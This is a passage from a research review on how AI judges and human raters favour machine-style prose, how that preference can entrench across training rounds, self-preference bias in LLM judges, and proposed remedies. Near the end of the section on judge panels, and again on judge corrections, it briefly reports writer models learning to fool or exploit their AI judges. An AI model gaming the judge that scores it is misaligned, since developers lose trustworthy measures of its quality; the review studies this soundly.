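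The growth mostly disappeared when each round of DPO started from the original model, even though the preferred answers still came from the previous round's model. The illustration may therefore overstate the effect for developers who start each generation from a fresh base model.

### A judge that changes along with the writer

So far, w has been constant. To represent a judge that learns its taste from the same data as the writer, let

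w = 0.5 + 0.4p

This judge has no preference when machine style is absent and picks machine style 90% of the time when it is universal. With 10% human text, the outcome now depends on the starting point. The style disappears if it starts below one-sixth of outputs and moves to five-sixths if it starts above that.

| Human text in each round | Final share, w fixed at 0.6 | Final share, w fixed at 0.77 | Changing judge: share needed for the style to survive | Changing judge: final share if it survives |
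|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 90% | 7% | 93% |
| 10% | 44% | 79% | 17% | 83% |
| 15% | 12% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 0% | 54% | Never survives | None |

This is the difference between a fixed bias and entrenchment. With a fixed bias, a developer who removes all but a trace of the style from the training data will see it return to the same level, because the judge hasn't changed. Replacing the judge with an unbiased one would let the style fade by a fraction λ in each round. With the changing judge, removing enough of the style once would keep it from returning, because the judge's preference would fade along with it. After a smaller reduction, such as from 83% to 30%, the style would eventually return to 83%.

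Adding human text also affects the two cases differently. With w fixed at 0.6, the final share shrinks smoothly to zero as human text approaches 17%. With the changing judge, the share is still about 50% just below 17% and drops to zero just above it.

Entrenchment would be hard to spot early, and a comparison of two successive models would probably miss it. With 10% human text, a style that starts at 20% rises to only 20.3% after one round and 25% after ten, and it doesn't pass 50% until the 23rd round.

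The 0.4 in the formula is not based on any measurement, and the result depends on it. With 10% human text and a judge that starts with no preference, the style would always die out unless w reached at least 0.72 when the style is universal. The judges in the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families showed no clear drift toward predictable stories over one generation. A judge that already had some bias would need less drift for the style to survive.

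Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, proved more general results of this kind. They assume that human users judge the outputs and that their preferences move toward whatever the model shows them. If training uses only the outputs that users pick, almost any kind of output can become the only one, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences. If every round also includes enough fixed reference data, the system reaches the same final state from any starting point. The proof uses conservative bounds, which require synthetic data to make up less than a sixth of each round's training data, however mild the users' preferences. The same equations could describe an AI judge, but only if its preferences move toward the text it trains on.

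### Models that learn from each other

Developers also train on text from other companies' models, whose judges may favor different writing. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyzed two models that each train on a mix of real data, their own output and the other's output, some of which users have selected. If the share of real data in both mixes exceeds a certain level, the pair settles into a single stable state. In that state, the gap between each model's average reward and the average reward from training on real data alone is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data in that model's mix.

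The proof assumes a well-behaved training objective with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, although the models in the main image experiment did settle. Machine style can also persist in a stable state. In the illustration with 10% human text and a w of 0.6, 44% of outputs are still in machine style at that point.

More selection by users brings an isolated model's output closer to what they want, but it can have the opposite effect when two models train on each other's answers. Suppose users of model A pick answers with more detail (+1), and those answers also happen to be shorter (−1 for length). For each unit of length A's answers lose, the answers it gets back from model B are half a unit shorter and 0.8 units less detailed. A's length settles at −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − …, or −2. Its detail settles at 1 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.6, so users who picked more detailed answers end up with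 less detail than they started with.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with the same structure, using a captioning model and an image model, in which selection pushes the rewarded trait up by 1 but its equilibrium value is 0.5 lower. With their numbers, repeated training would never reach that equilibrium, because deviations from it would grow about 1.6-fold on each pass through both models. The example above does settle, so the reversal doesn't depend on this instability.

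They also observed the reversal in an experiment with two image models. One model's users preferred warm colors, and the other's preferred cool ones. Half of each model's training data was real. Adding 2,000 selected images to the warm model's 8,000 made its output warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. With a larger share from the cool model, the extra images made its output less warm, with some of the selected data reflecting the preferences of the cool model's users.

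A developer might not notice such influence. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model entirely on each other's data, one to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each model's scores on its own task barely changed, but both models changed how they handled the other's kind of text. By analogy, if a developer used other models' answers to coding questions to train a model to write plainly, a test of essays might not reveal a problem.

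None of these experiments measured prose style. Mixing text from several models increased variety in the Llama 3.1 experiment, but that experiment used one round of training and no selection.

### How much human text enters each round

The share of AI text on the web is a rough estimate of λ for pretraining. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied an open version of the Pangram detector to 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

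An unfiltered snapshot would therefore have a λ of about 90%, and one restricted to new pages would have a λ of about 65%. Both are well above the 17% and 35% needed to eliminate the style in the illustration. But each round adds new pages, and λ will fall if models write more of them. If the AI share of new pages rose from 35% to 65%, λ would fall to 35%.

These figures are approximate. The Pew Research Center, which ran the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and that these are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release. It counts pages rather than words, and a page that a person drafted and an AI substantially edited can count as AI text.

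Machine style has also become more common on the web. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. But those constructions and typical AI vocabulary such as "delve" were slightly less common in early 2026 than in late 2025, even though the share of AI pages kept growing.

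Filtering can raise or lower λ. Suppose that AI wrote 35% of new pages. A detector that removed 90% of these and 1% of the human pages would raise λ from 65% to 95%. But developers also filter for quality, often with a model's help. If a quality filter favored polished prose and so kept 60% of the AI pages and 30% of the human ones, λ would fall to 48%. Such a filter is also a judge, and its preferences would affect far more text than those of a judge in post-training. The choice of sources also affects λ, since about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites showed signs of AI, compared with 9% on .com sites.

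In post-training, λ can be much lower. It was close to zero for Zephyr and about 25% for OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning. In the illustration, a λ of 25% would eliminate the style if w were 0.6, but the style would settle at about 38% of outputs if w were 0.77.

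## Human readers and raters who also favour machine style

These calculations apply equally to human judges. If human raters picked machine-style answers 60% of the time, training on their choices would spread the style as fast as training on an AI judge's verdicts, even without any AI feedback. People's preferences vary with the material. Readers in the earlier comparison leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts but against its product descriptions. Much of the newer evidence concerns short stories.

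### Higher ratings for ChatGPT's stories

Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, had 1,682 adults each read and rate one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that an AI had, whether or not that was true.

Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Ratings of ChatGPT's stories rose by another 3% when readers believed that a person had written them. The large number of readers makes the averages precise for these six stories, but three stories by ChatGPT and three by people are a small sample of writing. A single human story rated 17% below ChatGPT's average would account for the whole difference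 in quality if the other two matched that average.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports two further experiments in which 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Experience with AI improved their guesses, but familiarity with fiction did not. Human raters can therefore reward machine style without recognizing it.

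A study with far more stories found no such advantage. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories, written by ChatGPT and by 100 students, and had 380 people read one kind or the other. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but ChatGPT's less absorbing, whereas Sears and Weisberg's readers had found ChatGPT's more absorbing. The students were not professional writers, so exceptional talent doesn't explain the difference. How much readers like AI fiction seems to depend on the particular stories, and probably on the model and prompt too.

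### Kitsch that readers enjoy

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, suggest that people might enjoy machine stories yet find them hollow because the stories are kitsch. Kitsch has the outward features of art but aims at mass appeal. In the account they adopt, it relies on stock emotions, presents its subject in a conventional, instantly recognizable form, and adds little to what the audience already associates with it.

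The study used ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o summarized each one as a short premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In one original, a father sits drinking on a park bench with "nothing and no one left to return to". In GPT-4o's version, the father holds his dead daughter's stuffed lion, and the story ends as "a flicker of resolve" begins to stir.

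A group of 101 readers compared these pairs without knowing who wrote the stories. Each reader first chose one of four definitions of kitsch, then picked the kitschier story and the more enjoyable one in each pair. The last two columns are estimates that adjust for differences between readers and between pairs.

| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | Found the machine story kitschier | Enjoyed the machine story more, if they found it kitschier | Enjoyed the machine story more, if they found the human one kitschier |
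|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

Overall, readers found the machine story kitschier in 59.5% of comparisons and enjoyed it more in 67%. Those who understood kitsch as emotional or easy writing recognized it in GPT-4o's stories and tended to enjoy them anyway. Those who defined it as bad art seem mostly to have used the word for whichever story they liked less, so their answers are weak evidence about sentimentality. In a pilot study, 60 readers used their own definitions of kitsch, and their votes on which story was kitschier split almost evenly.

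Klinge and colleagues link the enjoyment to hedonic fluency, the psychological theory that people like things more when they can process them easily. This would be a human counterpart to an AI judge's preference for predictable text, although they did not measure how predictable the stories were. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study of more than 50,000 AI stories, which found that such stories over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy plots. Those findings also fit the fluency explanation.

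They argue that training on human feedback produces kitsch because it rewards whatever people like. Their experiment can't test this, since every machine story came from the same trained model. But it does show which way such feedback could push. In the illustration of repeated training, a judge who picked machine style 67% of the time would sustain it unless human text made up at least 25% of each round. (As with the product descriptions, the preference would probably be weaker between two answers from one model.)

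### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters systematically favor familiar text, and that this typicality bias is a major reason models' answers become less varied in post-training. They base this on findings in cognitive psychology and report evidence of the bias in preference datasets. According to the summary of their result in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tended to prefer answers to which base models assigned higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct.

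The reward equations show how training sharpens such a preference. Suppose raters reward an answer y for its quality, q(y), and also for its probability under the starting model, with a weight α:

r(y) = q(y) + α · log p₀(y)

Substituting this into the formula for the best solution gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

If α is 0, equally good answers keep their original proportions. If α and β are both 0.1 (values chosen only for illustration), the exponent is 2, so training squares the original probabilities and rescales them. Two equally good answers that started at 60% and 40% would end at 69% and 31%, and a split of 90% to 10% would become almost 99% to 1%. This is the same as sampling whole answers at half the temperature. The effect doesn't require an AI judge, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it, because a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly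 would also learn α.

Some of this preference may be good judgment, because correctness is only one part of quality and unusual wording in model text is often a mistake. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 professional writers examined expressions in *New Yorker* fiction and in passages by two OLMo models. Rarer wording was less likely to make sense in context in the models' text, but made no difference in the human text. Raters who have learned to distrust odd phrases in a chatbot's answers would therefore often be right, but training on their ratings could also suppress odd phrases that work.

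Typicality bias also can't explain all of post-training's effects on variety. The Olmo 3 models lost much of their variety during SFT, before any preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can leave a model's output either less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset. The choice of example answers may therefore matter as much as the raters' taste.

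### Overused words in scientific abstracts

Individual words are easier to trace than a whole style. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, given the first half of each. The post-trained model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves.

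Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They had the post-trained model write many abstracts from the same keywords, and chose 30 pairs of nearly equal length in which one abstract contained many of the words and the other few. They recruited 400 raters from the Global South, mostly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. The raters chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

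That result is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between texts, gives the same preference rate, 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Its p-value is tiny because it tests whether that rate differs from zero rather than from 50%. The 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference.

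If the preference is real, training could still magnify it. With β at 0.1, the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of an abstract full of these words by about 2.6. But raters chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use rose most, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stuck out to readers, much as "delve" has. If so, raters recruited now may differ from those whose choices trained the model.

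The two versions of Llama also differ in more than preference training. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause of the new vocabulary, but the post-trained version had also gone through SFT, the stage at which most of the change in predictability occurred in the OLMo-2 and Zephyr families. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap. It names human feedback as probably the decisive source of constructions such as "Not X. Y.", but this is an inference, because the paper compared human text only with text from post-trained models. It adds that a model could learn the construction from advertising copy and motivational posts in its pretraining data, before anyone rated its answers.

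It is also unclear why raters would favor these words. Nearly all of them were already becoming more common before language models arrived, and raters tend to be young, so Juzek and Ward suggest that the models may be speeding up an ordinary change in the language. People who skim unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality. Inattention was common in this experiment, where 158 of the 400 participants failed the attention checks. A developer with looser checks would train its reward model partly on the choices of people who had barely read the answers.

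### Crowds and experts

Human feedback also varies with who gives it. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes an experiment in which models imitated authors from instructions and a few examples. Readers with graduate training in creative writing usually preferred the human text, while educated readers recruited online often rated the AI text higher. (Fine-tuning the models on an author's books changed the experts' preference.) A developer who used the online readers' ratings as a reward would push the model toward prose that the experts liked less.

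*Death of the Novel(ty)* compares the two kinds of taste less directly. It used GPT-5 to count the novel expressions in each passage and those that didn't fit their context, then tested whether these counts predicted which of two passages people preferred. Experts made 450 of the comparisons and the public made another 450. An odds ratio above 1 means that readers tended to choose the passage with more of that kind of expression.

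| Feature | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Novel expressions | 1.88 | 1.24 |
| Expressions that don't fit | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Experts appear to value novelty more than the public does, but the gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.14, from the published standard errors). The two groups also judged different texts. The experts compared imitations of famous authors by trained writers with imitations by models, while the public compared the output of two models. If the human imitations contained more novelty, it could have affected the experts' choices more. The experts also seemed indifferent to ill-fitting expressions, but this may be only because GPT-5 had difficulty finding them.

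The professional writers' close reading is stronger evidence of what experts find lacking in machine prose. The odds that they judged an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5, Claude 4.1 and the OLMo models as for the *New Yorker* authors. *New Yorker* writing is a high standard for comparison, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each supplied only five passages. The result still suggests that experts would mark down some of what ordinary readers accept or enjoy.

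### Telling human and AI feedback apart

Returning to human feedback would not by itself remove machine style, especially if the raters were hurried members of the public. Whether AI feedback makes the problem worse depends on how the AI judge's preferences differ from those of the people it replaces. If the judge has the same preferences, using it instead of people makes no difference to style.

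A judge could also amplify a human preference without adding one of its own. Suppose people choose the machine-style answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, and a judge learns this rate exactly. If the developer records only the judge's more probable verdict, that verdict will favour machine style every time. Recording the judge's probabilities instead would avoid this. Majority voting amplifies the preference less. If five independent raters each choose machine style 60% of the time, the majority will choose it 68% of the time.

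An AI judge may instead depart from human taste altogether, as the models did when they favored product descriptions that people tended to reject. Haverals and Martin found a small difference in the other direction, with people choosing GPT-4's unlabeled passages slightly more often than the models did. Both experiments compared judgments of finished texts, and neither trained a model to write using either set of judgments.

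A matched training experiment would start with one model and one set of answer pairs. People and an AI judge would each label every pair, and the researchers would train a separate copy of the model on each set of labels. If the judge reproduces people's preferences, both copies should develop the same writing habits to the same degree. If it amplifies those preferences, the copy trained on AI labels would show the same habits more strongly. If its preferences differ from people's, that copy would develop different habits.

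The researchers would also need to make the human and AI labels equally consistent. People disagree with one another and lose concentration, which weakens the effect of their ratings on a model. An AI judge with the same preferences but more consistent verdicts would therefore appear to amplify those preferences. Randomly reversing some of its verdicts until they were as noisy as the human ones would show how much of the difference came from consistency. Training another copy of the model on experts' labels would separate the effect of using people from the effect of using a crowd. Finally, all the trained copies could judge the same new pairs of texts, to test whether AI feedback changes a model's preferences more than human feedback does.

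## Diverse judges, debiased judges and models trained out of the style

A developer who wants to weaken the loop can choose different judges, correct the judges' verdicts, or change how the writing model is trained. Most published remedies target self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own text. They may not reduce a preference for machine style that all judges share.

### What a panel of judges cancels

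Averaging several judges' scores dilutes each judge's preference for its own model's text but does not reduce a preference they all share. Judges' preferences for their own model families also mostly cancel out. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges scored their own family's answers an average of 6.7 points higher than other judges did. In a panel with one judge from each of the four families, that bonus would add about 1.7 points to each family's average score, so the families' ranking would hardly change.

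A majority vote can magnify a preference that judges share. The five judges of product descriptions chose machine text about 77% of the time. If nine judges each did so independently, the majority would choose it 97% of the time. The same effect makes a panel of independent judges more accurate than its members when each is usually right. Averaging the judges' probabilities instead of counting votes would keep the figure at 77%.

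Adding people to the panel helps only in proportion to their weight. When GPT-4 wrote the product descriptions, models chose its text 89% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. A panel of four such models and one person would average 78%. To bring that to 50%, people would need about 74% of the weight, which would lose most of the savings from using AI judges.

Real panels also contain fewer independent opinions than they have members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had already given their answers. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors coincided and converted the average correlation φ into an effective number of votes:

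n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation between judges' errors (φ) of 0.391, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the equivalent number was 2.0. Kohli measured errors, not taste in prose, but the result shows that judges from different companies can still make many of the same errors.

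More votes from one model family add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of only Qwen3 judges. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes. When all the judges received the same prompt, mixing families was not enough to make their errors independent.

A panel of nine judges costs roughly nine times as much to run as one judge of the same size. None of these panel studies used the verdicts to train a writer model. Zhou trained one on math problems using three judges, and it learned to fool all three.

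### How similar different models' answers are

Developers could also mix answers from several companies' models to try to get more variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' answers differ in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

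Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps. In their tests, when a model answered one request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues also found that AI judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

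Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared their results only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took pairs of the original answers that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs already had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the ideas were identified. In Jiang and colleagues' results, the figure was 61%, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

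Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the crowdworkers' submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words. The study put 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. In 20 categories with published human data, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The comparison is approximate because the human data came mostly from American students around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could.

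The census also compared older and newer models. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were under the pooled answers of all the others. Across six major providers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and the score). But the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance, when Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, while several of the fifth-generation Claude models became less so.

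This is evidence that models are very similar at any one time, but not that they are becoming more similar across the industry. It also concerns which words models choose, not their prose style, so two models that both name the oak could still describe it very differently.

### Hiding the writer's style from the judge

A developer can also rewrite the answers before judges compare them. When Chen and colleagues had both answers rewritten in one style, Llama-3.1-8B and other judges became less biased. Self-preference fell from 3.3 points to 1.4 for the 70B base version of Llama-3.1, and a "humorous" rewrite lowered it from 8.4 to 5.9 for the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Some bias remained, perhaps because judges also respond to an answer's content.

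Unlike a panel, rewriting answers before judging them removes the stylistic cue, so as a source of training reward it could weaken a preference that every judge shares. But a judge that saw only the rewritten version could not reward a well-made sentence or penalize a clumsy one, and the trained model's style would drift without guidance. Rewriting also needs an extra model call for every answer. In the bold-text experiment, where Llama wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, that would have meant 295,000 rewrites.

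In Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replacing just two words of an answer with synonyms made judges worse at recognizing their own answers and less likely to prefer their own incorrect ones. But when Mahbub and Feng neutralized the stylistic differences more completely, self-preference recovered. This may be because the judge then had mainly content to go on, and a model that answered a question wrongly may find the same wrong answer convincing again.

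Chen and colleagues also reduced self-preference by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 synthetic conversations, which made the two models more alike. Llama then favored its own answers by 2.1 points and Qwen by 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had post-trained on different data. If two models write the same way, neither has much of its own style to favor. If the whole industry trained models this way, judges would look fairer while a single style spread.

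### Changing how the judge decides

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed a judge model's internal activations as it ran by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in one direction without retraining. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models classified its votes for its own summaries as justified or unjustified.

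| Method | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best steering vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Two other steering vectors | 97% | 87% and 93% | 23% and 20% |
| DPO on the judge | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The two vectors in the middle row made the judge vote for GPT-3.5's summary in most cases, regardless of which summary was better, so they came closer to reversing the bias than to removing it. If the three kinds of vote were equally common, even the best vector would overturn as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, while DPO would overturn 19 correct verdicts for every 49 wrong ones. A developer who needs reliable verdicts for training would probably do better with DPO, although Barzdukas and colleagues present steering as the more effective method. Steering requires little computation but needs access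 to the judge's internals, which companies rarely give to outside users. A reminder about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of the unjustified votes.

A simpler method is to split up the question. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. This gives an overall impression of style less influence on the verdict. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in the four judges with the strongest bias. It fell by 69.9% in one of them, LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average drop in the other three was less than a fifth. The judges could still recognize clearly better answers about as well as before. Each verdict takes five choices instead of one, so it requires more computation.

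The 31.5% reduction applies to a judge's preference for its own answers, not to a preference for machine text that judges share. Yang and colleagues measured how often a judge chose its own answer and subtracted how often it chose other models' equally good answers, which removes any general preference for a style or length. Even if their method reduced the shared preference by the same proportion, a judge that picked machine style 77% of the time would still pick it about 68% of the time. In the earlier illustration, with 10% human text in each round, machine style would settle at 70% of outputs instead of 79%.

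### How much self-preference there was to remove

Some of the bias that these methods reduce may come from guessing rather than self-preference, since a judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated four published experiments, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng, with other models' equally inferior answers as a control. Over 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

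The control even reverses one piece of practical advice. Chen and colleagues had found less self-preference in larger judges and recommended using them. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges on the same kind of task:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Chance of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
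| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose the worse answer about half the time, no better than chance, whether it was their own or another model's. Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favored their own text. A larger judge is still the better choice for accuracy, but not necessarily for avoiding self-preference.

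In the reading-comprehension task from Mahbub and Feng's experiment, two of the three judges had no excess preference for their own answers. Disguising the answers could not remove an excess preference these judges did not have, so any improvement must have another cause.

This check doesn't weaken the evidence for a shared preference, such as the large gap between models and people in the product experiment. If a judge favors machine style no matter who wrote the text, that preference appears in both the test and the control and cancels out, so the check can't detect it.

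The studies tested all of these corrections on finished answers. None trained a writing model on the corrected verdicts, so it is unknown whether the improvement would survive once a model began adapting to the judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rubrics made a judge more accurate but did not stop writing models from exploiting it. The studies also did not follow any correction into a later generation. Corrections such as rewriting or a longer prompt leave the judge's weights unchanged, so a developer would have to apply them again in every round.

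### Fine-tuning a writer on books

Fine-tuning the model that does the writing has produced the most striking result with expert readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programs, and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. In one condition, the models received the same instructions as the writers. In the other, the researchers also fine-tuned them on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 131 members of the public then compared passages without knowing who had written them.

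When the models were given only instructions, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After fine-tuning, they preferred the machine passage in 62%. The Bradley–Terry reward gap moved from about 1.6 in favor of the human text to 0.5 in favor of the machine text. A fairly narrow kind of training was enough to reverse the experts' preference, so their earlier complaint was about something that language models can change.

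The public preferred the machine passages in both conditions. Their explanations were mostly about flow and clarity, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

This remedy needs a large body of good writing and a separate round of training for each author. Most suitable books are still under copyright, and US law on training with them is unsettled. The result also covers only short literary imitations. A general assistant also has to explain tax forms and debug programs, and fine-tuning on human answers made Llama models worse at some ordinary requests.

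Chakrabarty and Dhillon tested the models as writers, not as judges, and studied only one generation. If a developer trained the fine-tuned model further with an ordinary AI judge, the judge's preferences could bring back the machine style. Training a successor on the model's passages could instead preserve the new style. Comparing the two would show how durable the change is.

### Asking for variety and rewarding it

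The easiest way to change the writing is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models several versions of a request for a metaphor, such as one addressed to a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery". Among the answers that fitted a category, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest versions. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more of the answers fitted no category. The study did not test how good the metaphors were.

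Such requests can also lead models to a new cliché. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian". Prompting also works only while the prompt is present, unless developers remove the prompt and train a later model on the resulting answers.

Adding varied examples to the training data might have a longer-lasting effect, and training on text from several models made Llama's writing slightly more varied. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) doubt that this will be enough. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1's base model on about 1,000 examples that included metaphors, but none about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. The model still tended to use particular metaphors for most of these subjects, such as time as a river, so this tendency probably came from pretraining.

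Fortier and colleagues then added one new metaphor for each subject to the training set. If it used the image the model already used most, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. If it used an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not start using it. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. But in a follow-up, the model did start using the unlikely image when they repeated the example five to seven times, which was still less than 1% of the training set. A modest number of unusual examples can therefore change which image a model uses, at least for one prompt, though a few may have no effect.

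A reward for diversity would act on the writer during reinforcement learning. One simple version multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it. In the earlier case, seven machine-style answers score 0.80 and a plainer one scores 0.70. Each machine-style answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward falls to 0.11. The plain answer differs from all seven, so its reward stays at 0.70. The update now favors the plain style, although the judge still scores the machine style higher.

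As plain answers became more common, their advantage would shrink. In a large group, the two styles would earn equal rewards when 53% of the answers were in machine style. The judge's scores alone would push that share toward 100%, so the diversity term would limit machine style even though the judge would still favor it.

This kind of reward has its own drawbacks. In the same group of eight, a poor answer that scored only 0.15 would beat seven good ones only because it was different. The training program also has to compare every pair of answers, which means 28 comparisons for a group of eight. How it measures difference matters even more, because if it compared meanings, the model could earn the reward by varying its subjects while keeping the same sentence rhythms and stock phrases. And if all eight answers were in machine style, there would be no stylistic difference to reward.

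Further training can make a model's choices less uniform. In Parikh's census, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave far less conventional answers than V3-0324, although both descend from the same base model. On average, V3.2's answers were about a third as probable as V3-0324's, measured against the distribution of the other models' answers. Much of the difference disappeared when Parikh asked for each model's single most likely word, so the later training had mainly widened the range of answers the model sampled.

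Parikh notes that training methods that account for diversity now exist, and suggests running a fixed public test on every new release to see whether these methods reach commercial models. For prose, the test would need to measure style as well as word choice, and include each model's judgments of a fixed set of texts.
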